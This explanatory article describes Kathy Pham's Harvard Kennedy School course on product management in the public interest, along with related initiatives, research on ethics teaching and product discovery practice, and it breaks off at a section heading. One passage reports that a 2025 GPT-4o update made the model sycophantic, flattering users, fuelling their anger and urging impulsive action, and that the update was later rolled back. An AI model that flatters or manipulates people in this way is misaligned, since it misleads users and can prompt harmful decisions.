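# Kathy Pham's Harvard Kennedy School course on product management and society

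## The course and its place in public-interest technology education

"Product Management and Society: Building Technology in the Public Interest" is a course at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of government and public policy. Kathy Pham, a computer scientist who has built software at Google and in the White House, created the course and teaches it. The course covers the work of product managers, who decide with their teams what a product should do, for whom and in what order, usually without formal authority over those teams. Pham's premise is that the people who make these decisions also shape the product's effects on society. People who care about public policy therefore have reason to learn how to make these decisions.

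### What a product manager does

A product manager's job is hard to define because it may cover anything from a single feature to a whole product line. Christina Wodtke, in *Building a Product Management Class*, an account of designing such a course, reduces the job to balancing three requirements. The product must serve the organisation's goals or bring in revenue, the team must be able to build it, and people must want it enough to keep using it.

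Suppose a state government wants an online application for food assistance. Designers plan the screens and wording and watch whether applicants can follow them. Engineers decide how to build the system and build it. A project manager keeps the agreed work on schedule and within budget. The product manager decides what that work should be: whether applicants need an online form at all, whether the first version should serve new applicants or people who are renewing, which features can wait, and how the team will know whether it has helped anyone. On a small team, one person may do several of these jobs, though each involves different questions.

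Product managers cannot give orders as a chief executive can, although people often call them the CEO of the product. The designers, engineers and marketers they work with do not report to them and want different things. Wodtke says designers may push for a delightful experience that does not fit the business goals, while engineers may want to try a new programming language that will make the product harder to support later. The product manager has to win them over through argument, trust and negotiation, and Wodtke devotes one part of the class to those skills. Another part covers specifications and roadmaps, the documents in which a product manager sets out what the team will build and when, knowing that the plan will probably change.

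Wodtke describes product managers as "ultimately responsible for the business success" of what they make. That standard does not fully fit a public agency, which has no sales to measure and whose users often cannot switch to another provider. Someone has to define success another way, and much of what distinguishes Pham's course follows from that.

### The course

Harvard Kennedy School lists the course as DPI-678M, where the M marks a half-semester module. The school intends the course for anyone who wants to understand the product manager's role in building public-interest technology services in any sector. It requires no experience in software, product management or design.

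Students learn how product managers set strategy, define a product, advocate for its users, test prototypes, choose metrics, run tests and manage stakeholders. Most of these topics would fit in any product management course. The school's description also lists building in equity by design, integrating ethical considerations, prioritising accessibility and understanding policy factors among the ordinary skills of the job. The course also aims to teach students how to work with product managers, which matters for officials who will never hold the job but will one day commission software, pay for it or be accountable for it.

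Freund's 2020 alumni profile, *Kathy Pham, CS 07, MS CS 09*, reports that the curriculum covered building technology, product management and user research, and that Pham asked students broader questions in every class. These included whether user researchers were going out into the community, which parts of it they were reaching, and whether a tool would spread existing problems. Pham said that the course aimed to "weave gender, race, justice, and equality into basic concepts" of building technology.

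No syllabus is public, including on the Kennedy School's course entry, so the readings, assignments and grading are unknown outside the class. The course's guests give some idea of the teaching. Product and Society, the initiative that Pham founded alongside the course, lists practitioners who have shared their experience with the class, several of them from the US Digital Service (USDS), a technology unit that the White House set up in 2014. Marianne Bellotti spent three years there rescuing old federal computer systems, and Amanda Miklik worked there on user research and plain language. Other guests include Vanessa Larco from venture capital, Paulina Bustos from civic technology in Mexico, and Sabelo Mhlambi from research on technology and human rights in sub-Saharan Africa. The initiative says its guests enriched the course's material on metrics, procurement, content strategy and discovery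 sprints, which are short periods of research into a problem and the people it affects before anyone builds anything. Procurement is especially relevant to product managers in government, where outside vendors build much of the software, while those at software companies can go a long time without thinking about it.

The course is still running. It appears under Pham's name in Harvard Kennedy School's *Our Offerings*, the catalogue for 2026–27.

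### Pham's career, and Product and Society

Pham was a product manager at Google and then a founding product and engineering member of USDS. She later became the first Deputy Chief Technology Officer for product and engineering at the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces US consumer protection and competition law. In 2023, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, she became the first executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the President on artificial intelligence. She has also taught product management at Harvard Business School.

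Pham's current work is on a different subject. Her Harvard Kennedy School faculty page describes her as the founder of Agents of Purpose, a lab that studies human agency as AI spreads, looking at what AI can do and what people should still choose to do themselves. It is unclear how much of this work is included in the course, though the Kennedy School names AI and machine learning among the specialisms a product manager has to work with.

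The course developed alongside Product and Society, which Pham officially launched at the Kennedy School in 2018 after years of preparation. Product and Society lists the first run of the course among its earliest projects but gives no year for it. Two meetings on product management in the public interest followed, in 2019 and 2020. Students and recent graduates did much of the work. Emily Chi and Emily Guo, both former course assistants, co-led the 2020 meeting, and Sahil Joshi and Isabel Schunemann led a case study on product management at the US Department of Education.

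Joshi and Schunemann also led a discussion group called Product and Pretzels. According to Product and Society's *Product and Pretzels Study Group*, the organisers planned three one-hour meetings in April 2023 for fewer than 25 students, who would debate privacy, testing, metrics and how to make money from products.

The initiative's most substantial product is the Product Management and Society Playbook, which Pham wrote with four former students and teaching assistants: Devyn Greenberg, Joshi, Medha Patki and Nagela Nukuna. They had planned to release it in the autumn of 2021. It still carries a beta label and was last updated in May 2024. Shorenstein Center's *Product Management and Society Playbook*, an introduction from the Kennedy School's centre for media and politics, describes it as a practical guide for people who build technology in government, companies and non-profits, with nine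 sections that follow the development of a product. The guide draws on the course and, without a syllabus, is the closest thing to a public record of what Pham teaches. It is a loose record, because five people wrote it for working practitioners and a reader cannot tell which parts come up in class, or for how long.

The later jobs of Pham's assistants suggest that this kind of training can lead to both government and industry. Product and Society lists Nukuna as a product manager at USDS and Ayush Chakravarty as a product manager at a contractor, working on the federal government's search service. It also lists Guo at the property site Zillow and Santiago Melo at Amazon. Assistants are a self-selected few, so their careers are weak evidence about the class as a whole.

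### Public-interest technology and other ways of teaching it

*Product Management and Society Playbook*, by Greenberg, Joshi and colleagues, places its work in the field of public-interest technology, as defined by the Ford Foundation and New America, a Washington think tank. The field consists of technologists who work to ensure that technology is "created and used responsibly". They point out where technology could do more for the public good, and they sometimes question whether a given technology should exist at all. The definition of a technologist here is much broader than in everyday usage and includes engineers, designers, legal experts, artists, activists and members of the communities where the technology is deployed. By this definition, a policy student who cannot code may still be a technologist, and Pham's course makes roughly that assumption about its students.

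Universities entered public-interest technology partly because the field's funders wanted them to. In a Ford Foundation-sponsored series in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jenny Toomey and Latanya Sweeney argue that computer science departments too often teach technical skills in isolation, so talented engineers graduate without the training to draw on sociology or public policy and fail to foresee how their products will affect people. They cite as a precedent public-interest law, which foundations, advocates and communities built into an ordinary part of legal practice.

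Pham has also worked to change how engineers learn about society. She helped lead the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition with up to $3.5 million in prizes that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced in October 2018. It supported universities in building ethics and responsibility into the core curriculum of computer science degrees. She explained the reasoning to Freund by comparing it to designing a car. Every small design decision affects how the car turns out, so it makes no sense to wait until it is finished to ask what is wrong with it. In her view, engineers likewise have to consider ethics while they are building.

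In the same interview, she said this approach had limits. "We can't just put all the computer science people into a room together," she said, tell them to think harder, and expect solutions. They also need people from the social sciences, philosophy, law and history. The Kennedy School course can be read as complementing Mozilla's programme, which teaches ethics to programmers so that they see the consequences of the code they will write. Pham's course teaches policy students, many of whom already think about consequences in their jobs, how a product team works, so that they know which decisions matter and when the team makes them. Both approaches leave gaps, since a programmer well trained in ethics may have no say in what the team builds, and a policy graduate who does have a say will depend on others to judge what is technically possible.

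Stanford University offers a closer comparison because it also teaches ethics within a product management course. Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Human Centered Product Management* describes a class on dealing with customers and coworkers that puts negotiation and conflict resolution first and also takes students through a cycle of software development. An ethics lecture then covers a case such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Students examine how the team's definition of the problem, its design decisions and the goal it chose to optimise build certain social values and forms of power into the product, and how a product manager might reopen choices that have come to seem inevitable. Wodtke, who built the class, made ethics a regular part of it. Each week students read a case or article that posed an ethical dilemma, on topics ranging from controversial uses of AI to office romance, and brought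 questions to discuss.

Wodtke and Pham both treat ethics as part of a product manager's job, and differ more in what else they teach. Wodtke's Stanford course covers market segmentation, business models and competitive analysis, whereas the Kennedy School's description mentions market factors only briefly, alongside policy. Wodtke's students learn to question a product's values while remaining answerable for its business results, but Pham's start from the public interest and have to learn how products work.

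The course is now one of many on technology at the Kennedy School. The most similar in the 2026–27 catalogue is probably "Prototypes, Pilots, and Production", on building and buying technology for public policy. The catalogue also lists "Code4Policy", in which students design and build digital public services with AI, and courses on digital government, AI governance and the science of generative AI. *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that the school's ten-year plan includes a technology policy concentration for students of its master's in public policy and two new professors of AI and policy. The school will also consider a degree in technology policy. Jeremy Weinstein, the dean, wants students to use AI assistants to write code and analyse data, so that they do not remain "passive consumers" of AI.

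AI assistants change the setting of Pham's course. When she began teaching it, a policy student who wanted a piece of software needed engineers to build it, and much of the course's value lay in showing students how to work with them. Students who can build a working prototype with an AI assistant in an afternoon have less need for that skill. They still have to decide whether anyone needs the software, but now without engineers who might have raised the question.

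### The government employers since January 2025

Several guests in Pham's course came from USDS, which also hired at least one of the course's assistants. According to *DOGE* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, President Trump renamed the unit the US DOGE Service by executive order on 20 January 2025 and moved it out of the Office of Management and Budget, where it had been since 2014. The order also created a temporary organisation within it to advance the programme of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort. Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul* puts the early losses at 40 layoffs and 21 resignations in protest.

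The temporary organisation ended as scheduled on 4 July 2026, but the wider unit remains and is hiring. *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (FedScoop, April 2026) reports that Chase Ausley, one of the unit's directors, estimated its staff at about 90 and expected close to 100 within a month or so. Asked whether cutting staff and contracts was still part of the mission, Ausley replied that the unit was focused on technology strategy for agencies. Amy Gleason, its acting administrator, said it was largely continuing the mission of the old USDS (Bogardus and Waldman, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, 2026). Both were speaking for their own organisation, and the executive orders of early 2025 also gave some of its staff a role in shrinking the federal workforce and cutting regulations. GAO thinks some of that work may continue.

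The other federal unit of this kind, 18F, has closed. It was a team within the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, and it helped other agencies modernise their technology. Eaves and Hartley (2025), in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, recall it as best known for helping the tax authority create a free website for filing returns. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported that about 85 employees received dismissal notices on 1 March 2025, in a round of cuts in which the office was classed as "non-critical".

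How a graduate gets into product work in Washington now depends more on experience. Ausley told FedScoop that the US DOGE Service typically hires mid-career people with a background in management. People starting their careers can apply to Tech Force, a separate scheme that brings technologists into government for two-year terms. Some Kennedy School students already have years of work experience and could apply to the DOGE Service, but they may not want to. Elizabeth Linos, a professor of public policy and management at the school, told Bogardus and Waldman that DOGE had done lasting damage to the government's ability to recruit the next generation of talent. This is her expert judgement, given without figures on applications, though the layoffs and closures give a cautious graduate some reason to share it.

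The universities' side of the field has fared better. Its main association is the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN). Campus Technology's *Colleges Form Network to Support Public Interest Tech* (2019) reports that 21 colleges and universities, including Harvard, formed the network in March 2019 with money from the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and New America. By the time Toomey and Sweeney wrote, it had 49 members and eight international affiliates. In early 2026, PIT-UN was signing up members for the 2026–27 academic year, asking each institution for a commitment signed by its leadership and for people to attend its online meetings, a policy workshop and a working group. It also invited proposals for a fifth year of hackathons, and PIT-UN's *Registration* announced a one-day summit in Los Angeles and online for 14 October 2026. The network still depends on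 foundations. Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2023) records one of its grants, $1 million in September 2023, with a 36-month term that ended in September 2026.

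## Why product decisions matter to society, and how far a product manager controls them

The case for Pham's course depends on three claims, which she has made mostly in talks and interviews. The first is that small decisions made while building a product largely determine what it will do to people, and are hard to undo. The second is that the people building the product have the power to decide differently. The third is that people who learn to think about such decisions in a classroom will make better ones at work. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

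### Small decisions and their effects

In 2020, Pham compared software with a car to argue that the important moment comes early, while the team is still making choices that look minor. Her example that year was the switch to online classes. She told Freund that the engineers who set out to support remote learning did not always know which students had internet access.

In June 2021 she made the point about reversal more directly on Melissa Perri's product management podcast. "The moment something is built it's really hard to reverse," she said, and she wanted teams to make that knowledge part of their culture. The episode notes, Product Thinking's *Building Responsible Products with Kathy Pham* (2021), also paraphrase her as saying that bias gets into a product when the people who build an algorithm have blind spots or make terrible assumptions, because they build in problems that already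 exist in the world and pass them on through code.

Pham gave her fullest list of harms in *Harvard Commencement Speech 2019, Technology and Responsibility*, her May 2019 address to graduates of Harvard Extension School. She listed recommendation algorithms that spread anti-vaccine rhetoric, algorithms that radicalised young people, facial recognition software that perpetuated racial bias, and systems that deepened inequality in the courts and in hiring. She counted some of her own work among the problems. She had worked on Google Search, which she said can promote bias, and led a small team at Google Health, which closed partly because it did not understand what patients and the people caring for them needed. Later, while working on hospital data at IBM, she learned that the company's technology had helped to collect data for the Holocaust, and saw how easily someone could use her own work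 for a different purpose.

Pham did not trace these harms to particular decisions by particular teams. Two cases from outside her talks show the connection between decisions and harms in more detail, though no public record links either case to the course.

The first is a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems find patients with complex needs for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave every patient a risk score, automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

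No database records health need as a number, so the developers used the cost of a patient's care to stand in for it. This was reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. Although the software did not use race, it scored Black patients as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

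A team that checked this product in the usual way would have found little wrong, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. To isolate the effect of this design decision, Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, which differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

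The same case gives weaker support to Pham's view of reversal. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the problem and worked with the researchers on a remedy. They kept the existing data and training process and changed only the target, to one that combined health with cost. In tests, this cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The decision was fairly easy to undo once somebody noticed the problem, but noticing it took outside researchers with unusual access to the software's workings. A more recent method may help teams check for themselves before launch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a technique for comparing possible targets, which identified the least biased one from only 1,024 patient records.

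A company can withdraw software even faster when it runs on the company's own servers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, among other changes, it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

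The decision to release the new model was close. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and the release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI went with the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". Its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking a launch over such doubts even when the A/B results look good.

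OpenAI began a full rollback on the Monday after the release, and it took about 24 hours. Software is easier to reverse than a car, so "hard to reverse" is probably the wrong description of the danger. The team could restore the old model in a day, but it could not take back advice that people had already acted on. Pham's claim is stronger if it is about harm that builds up before anyone notices. Both cases are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often a small decision turns out this badly.

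### Who has the power to decide

In a 2019 keynote at a product management conference in San Francisco, Pham said that the people who build products hold the power. She accepted that companies have hierarchies, but said the real power over a product comes from the team's ability to ask what it will do to society, according to Mind the Product's report of the talk, *Product, Society, and Ethics by Kathy Pham* (2019). Team members can ask at a daily meeting, when they choose what to measure or when they set up a test, and they should call in experts when the findings become worrying.

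This claim is about asking questions, and it leaves open whether anyone has to act on the answers. It is also vague about who the builders are. In the Extension School address, Pham told people who write code that code gave them power. Her course attributes much the same power to product managers, although most of them don't write code.

The host of FWD50's *FWDThinking Episode 2* (2020), a discussion of government product management in which Pham took part, had been a product manager for more than a decade. He called it one of the broadest and most influential jobs in an organisation, but one "with very little authority". Consistent with this, 83% of the 731 respondents to the survey in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) managed nobody. Executives set a product manager's targets, the promotion system rewards some kinds of work over others, and the law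 rules some options out. Sometimes an industry has already made the choice. Health-risk software was normally designed to predict cost, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they did so. A product manager who wanted to predict illness instead would have had to argue against the industry's measure of quality.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues tested how much power product managers have over the responsible use of generative AI. Earlier research had described them as gatekeepers, largely because engineers and ethics specialists saw them that way. Smith and colleagues sought product managers' own views, interviewing 25 in the United States and surveying 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada.

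The interviewees tended to see themselves as guardrails, people who uphold standards that someone more senior has set. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. Another, who wanted a promotion, said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately decides on ethics if engineers believe that product managers do and product managers believe that their own managers do.

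Respondents were much more likely to have taken steps that required little help from others. About 80% had taken at least one step towards using AI responsibly. The most common, at 47%, was protecting data privacy, which one person can do without permission. Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues compared these answers with conditions at each respondent's workplace, adjusting for firm size and industry. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a respondent had taken any given step were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high as where no such support existed. Respondents with clear incentives were more likely to have audited AI tools and tested for bias, but incentives had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy or documenting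 how a system works.

The most striking figure is that respondents whose companies had a generative AI policy had 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. This needs caution, because only about 43 people in the survey had done any. Odds are not the same as likelihood, although the paper's abstract equates them. The survey also cannot show that policies cause good practice, since a company that cares about the subject may both write a policy and run the tests. Respondents reported on their own behaviour, and only 49% described their role as product manager, while 24% worked in product marketing. Google funded the research. Even so, the general pattern is credible, and it fits poorly with Pham's 2019 claim, because the steps most likely to catch a problem like the one in the hospital software are ones a product manager can rarely take alone.

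Pham could reply that influence without authority still has some effect, as the 80% who took some step suggest. She gave a good example in the FWD50 discussion. Government staff believed that the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies collect information, forbade them to talk to students about applying to college. A product manager who had read the rules could explain why this was untrue and get the research started. A well-informed argument can remove some limits on a product manager, as in this case, but it is unlikely to change a promotion system.

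Another response is to bring in people with more expertise. Pham has argued for this since at least April 2018, when she spoke at the Berkman Klein Center's *Honoring All Expertise*, an event that brought computer scientists together with historians, lawyers, philosophers and scholars of race and gender. In the Extension School address, she said that understanding the humanities better might have helped developers foresee how bad actors would hijack news feeds and search rankings. But specialists can make the problem in Smith's interviews worse, because once a company has an ethics team, everyone else can assume that team is handling ethical problems.

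Pham's later answer to this is to put the specialists inside the product team. In All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, given while she was a vice president at the software company Workday, she recommends "responsible tech champions" within product teams, modelled on the security champions that some organisations have. She describes the biggest barrier as a gap in language. Specialists in responsible technology cannot always turn a concern into something engineers can build, and engineers struggle to explain their own difficulties. Her explanation is plausible, but such champions would not have been enough at OpenAI. Testers there were already part of the process and managers understood their doubts, but no rule gave those doubts any weight against the numbers.

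Pham's career may be the best reply. She later helped build the Federal Trade Commission's first Office of Technology, and she would have had little reason to do so if product teams could manage on their own. In 2019 she was already urging engineers to consider working in government, partly so that it could deal with technology companies knowledgeably. Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that regulation and industry standards may be necessary to make companies reward responsible work. On this view, the policy students in Pham's class matter more as future officials, who will write the rules and contracts that product managers work under, than as future product managers. That makes the course easier to defend, but only by accepting that some of the power lies outside the product team.

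### Whether teaching changes conduct

No evaluation of Pham's course is public. The closest evidence is about ethics teaching in computer science degrees, the kind Mozilla's programme supported, and most of it comes from asking students what they think.

Harvard's own scheme, which puts short ethics sessions into ordinary computer science courses, is an early example. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in a survey of the pilot, more than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting. In all but two classes, more than 80% said they would be interested in more ethics in later courses. This is an excellent result for a new kind of class, but it doesn't show that students will use what they learned.

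Later studies measured students' confidence in handling ethical problems as well as their interest in ethics. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students choose jobs, summarises one line of this research, which used surveys. Horton and colleagues found that several ethics sessions in one semester did not raise students' confidence. Scores fell between semesters, although another session could restore them to their original level. If the effect fades that quickly, a half-semester course that students take once would have difficulty influencing a decision five years later.

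The most encouraging result comes from *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025). Students who had completed an ethics course scored higher on personal effectiveness, roughly the belief that they can bring about change, and on system responsiveness, roughly the belief that institutions will listen. The differences remained after allowing for demographics and student status, but some students may have taken the course because they already held these beliefs. The results also suggest that ethics teaching is better at conveying that ethics matters in general than at fostering concern for social justice and different perspectives. Pham has said she wants to build those concerns into her class.

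All of this evidence concerns attitudes. There is almost none about conduct at work, as researchers in the field admit. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) concluded that firm judgements about the benefit to society would require a much longer study that followed students into their jobs. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) still listed the move from classroom discussion to professional decisions as an open question. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) noted that nobody had even tested whether students in theory courses carry ethical reasoning into their next technical course.

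The effect may be smaller at work than in class. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites research suggesting that when the most desirable jobs reward only technical skill, students learn that they do not need ethics. A graduate who joins a company like those in Smith's interviews may remember everything from class and still lose the argument, because believing that institutions will listen helps only if the company does listen.

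Unlike an ethics session in a programming class, Pham's course teaches a way of working, including whom to talk to and what to measure. Working habits may last longer in a busy office than attitudes do. This is a guess, but the Kennedy School could test it. If the course is oversubscribed, the school could allot places by lottery and, a few years later, ask colleagues of the applicants who won and lost places what those applicants had done on real projects.

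### What people should keep doing themselves

Pham's recent work is about an earlier decision, whether a product should take over a task at all. Her lab is based on a framework called CAP, for capability, agency and purpose, according to her Harvard Kennedy School profile. It is a way to distinguish what AI can do from what people should keep for themselves, and to examine the reasons. Pham is still writing the book about it, and only this outline is public so far.

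Pham was already working on this idea in 2018, when she co-founded ai-in-the-loop. The project reversed the engineering idea of keeping a human in the loop of an automated system, and asked how AI could fit into people's lives. Her opinion article for Fortune, *Forget the Turing Test. AI needs to pass the Summer Camp Test* (Pham, 2024), began with the enormous spreadsheet she dreaded returning to as she tried to enrol her children in summer camp. Despite the excitement about AI, it was not much help. She wanted less hype about omnipotent machines and, in a passage the Berkman Klein Center quoted, "systems built to solve real problems".

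Pham would happily have handed that job over, so the problem there was capability. In the All Tech Is Human interview, she worries about the opposite case, in which AI takes decisions away from people "at the very moments we most want to keep" them. She says people sometimes want to give up control because they need help, and sometimes want to keep it because they find purpose in the task. One of her talks is called "Should AI Read Bedtime Stories to Our Kids?" An AI system can read a story aloud well, but a parent who would gladly hand over the camp spreadsheets may still want to do the reading.

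This adds a kind of harm that was missing from the 2019 list. Biased software and misinformation are failures, and better testing might catch them. But a product that works as its makers intended, and that people use every day, could still take away something they would rather have kept, and its usage figures would look like success. The framework does not yet cover who should decide when people disagree, or what happens when an employer buys software that its staff must use. A product manager who sets the default for millions of users decides for many of them.

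Product managers face the same question about their own jobs. The full title of *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* includes the words "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors", so a person still has to answer for what a product does, even if an AI system writes the specification. Pham also names accountability, along with meaning and dignity, as a reason to keep some things human.

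## How the course teaches students to build a product

The Playbook is the main public source on the course's working method. Greenberg and colleagues built it around the question of how to make products that "more responsibly and equitably serve the public good". Each section has an overview, key considerations and further resources. They name three influences: the values of USDS; equityXdesign, which combines design with work on equity; and the Digital Services Playbook, a US government guide. The OECD describes that guide as 13 "plays" drawn from successful practice in companies and government.

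Most of the Playbook's steps match topics in Harvard Kennedy School's course description or topics that guests have covered in class, but long-term maintenance does not.

The state that wants an online application for food assistance is a useful example for following the steps. All its details here are invented.

### The problem and the people it affects

Greenberg and colleagues advise, "Own the problem, not the product." The agency in the example starts with a product, an online form, and the product manager has to decide what problem it would solve. If families are losing benefits because renewal letters go to old addresses, a better form for new applicants will not help them. Greenberg and colleagues want the team to go where the users are and to treat lived experience, the humanities and knowledge of older systems as expertise. In the example, caseworkers and families would help define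 the problem along with the agency's managers.

Choosing which problem to solve is hard. As cutle.fish's *50 product lessons* points out, a problem at one level of an organisation is a solution to a problem at a higher level. "The form takes too long" is a problem for a designer, but a faster form is only one possible answer to "eligible families go hungry". Choosing the level therefore rules out many answers. A team that has chosen badly can usually list its features but cannot say whose life will change if they work.

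The product manager then lists the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the product, and tells them its goals and plans. The Playbook's main addition here is people who are affected by the product but don't use it, so a list of only users, managers and suppliers is probably incomplete. For example, an applicant may have to report a flatmate's income, which gives the state data about someone who never opened the form. A designer interviewed in Built In's *Ethical UX Design Fosters Inclusivity* says Facebook may hold a "shadow profile" of someone who has never joined, because friends tag that person in photographs.

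For sorting out roles, Greenberg and colleagues suggest a model like RACI, a chart of who does what on a piece of work or a decision. The letters stand for four roles:

- **Responsible:** the people who do the work.
- **Accountable:** the person who approves the work and answers for the result.
- **Consulted:** the people who give their views before the decision.
- **Informed:** the people who hear about it afterwards.

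Suppose the team must decide which documents applicants have to upload. A designer and an engineer are responsible, and the director of the food programme is accountable. The team consults lawyers, caseworkers and some applicants, and informs the call centre. If two directors each think they are accountable, the decision will stall or the team will make it twice.

RACI shows who has a say, but it does not give anyone more power. *First principles*, from the training site Product Management Pro, describes a similar chart in which the job of contributors is "to be heard, not to veto". Likewise, the team can ask applicants in the consulted column for their views, ignore those views and still have followed the chart correctly. An affected non-user, such as the flatmate, may not be consulted at all, because the team has to find him first.

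### The discovery sprint

Greenberg and colleagues' firmest advice is "Never skip the discovery sprint." They want one before every new feature as well as every new product. The product manager decides what the team has to learn first and from whom.

Much of this is ordinary practice. The Maryland Product Symposium (2024) lists interviews, surveys, field studies and data analysis among the methods of discovery, and assigns the work to the product manager, designer and lead engineer. Discovery can take hours, weeks or months. The Playbook adds the community and society to what the team researches. In the example, the team would interview people who gave up on the paper form as well as people who finished it, and would ask caseworkers what happens when an application arrives with mistakes.

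Organisations skip discovery because of time pressure, cost, lack of knowledge or lack of support from management, according to the Maryland Product Symposium. Government has a further obstacle in rules that staff believe in but that do not exist, which the speakers in the FWD50 discussion called folklore. Pham gave an example she credited to Erie Meyer, the belief that the Paperwork Reduction Act banned talking to students. She did not think anyone had acted out of malice. Teams had probably passed the belief down over the years until nobody checked it, so the user research did not get done.

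Katherine Benjamin, then a deputy chief technology officer for New York City, had met the same belief while working for the government of Ontario. Canadian officials may not engage with users for a certain period before an election. She suspected that staff remembered the warnings from every election and became afraid to talk to users at all. When Ayushi Roy arrived at 18F, she heard that her new job, working with state and local governments, was not allowed. She found the agreement that permitted it under certain conditions. Her advice was to "retry all the doors". Pham pointed out that a product manager from a private company would rarely have had to correct such beliefs.

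Teams can also learn the wrong thing from discovery. Technology companies have defended giving voice assistants female names and voices by saying their research showed that users preferred them. Product Talk's *Rethinking Product Discovery with Justice, Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion in Mind* objects that this explanation is incomplete, because users also apply stereotypes about caring women to these machines. The companies used research about customer satisfaction to settle a question about society. One warning sign is that a round of discovery doesn't change the original plan at all.

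Willison (2026), in *Don't "Trust the Process"*, discusses a talk by Jenny Wen, a design lead at Anthropic, who argued that researching users and drawing up plans before building may be out of date, because AI makes prototypes quick to produce and designers can rely on those instead. Willison adds that AI-assisted programming makes building the wrong thing much less wasteful. But Mind the Product's *The Archive* introduces a 2026 article on Pham with the worry that teams able to build and release a product in minutes have less time to ask whom it affects.

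Both points are right, but they concern different risks. A team now loses very little by building a bad prototype, while a bad food-assistance form still leaves a family without groceries. Prototypes are also good for finding out what users think, but they reveal little about people who will never use them. "Never skip discovery" therefore makes more sense today as a rule for releasing a product than for starting to build one.

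### Words, first releases and short cycles

Greenberg and colleagues make the product's wording a separate step, though many product teams would leave it to the end. They want the product manager to give priority to how the product communicates with people, "especially when things go wrong". If the food-assistance site crashes as someone presses "submit", she could see "Error 500", or she could see a message that her answers are saved and today still counts as her application date, with a number to call. For the second message to be true, the agency must already have decided that today counts, and the engineers must have built a way to save the answers. Teams that leave the wording until last will get duplicate applications and helpline calls about the same screen.

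Greenberg and colleagues say words are the best way to build trust with users. That is probably too strong, because a clear message telling someone their application was lost doesn't recover the application.

The team then designs, builds and tests in short cycles, and the product manager decides what goes into each one. This is standard in government too. 18F's *Build the product* tells teams to test each increment with users. The Playbook adds that teams should consider short- and long-term effects on society at every step, alongside users' needs. Product Thinking reports that Pham has also said teams should build in accessibility and security from the beginning.

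Short cycles usually begin with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that will prove the idea or remove the largest risk. The host of the FWD50 discussion firmly believed that a team that isn't ashamed of its first release has released it too late. Benjamin objected that this is risky in government, where teams often have no time to return to a rough first release because other work takes priority. The people left out of the first version then stay left out, and she thought much digital inequality begins this way, unintentionally.

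Her remedy was to start with the people at the two ends of the distribution, whose needs are greatest. A design that works for them will probably work for those in the middle "by default". This makes sense for many accessibility features, but it is less convincing where needs conflict, for example if one applicant wants every question explained and another can barely load the page.

Roy, who took part in the same discussion, has since described another approach. Mind the Product's *What most PMs get wrong about working in the public sector* (2026) covers her work on Direct File, the tax authority's free filing service. The team released it to the authority's own staff first, then expanded access based on how complicated people's taxes were rather than on household income. Roy calls this thin-slicing. The first release can be small because it covers few situations, without being rough for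 the people it covers. Staff are an easier audience than the public, though, and Roy also advises testing on the devices people use, such as $20 flip phones and library computers. Benjamin's warning already applies to any project that leaves all its accessibility work to a "phase two" with no budget.

### Choosing what to measure

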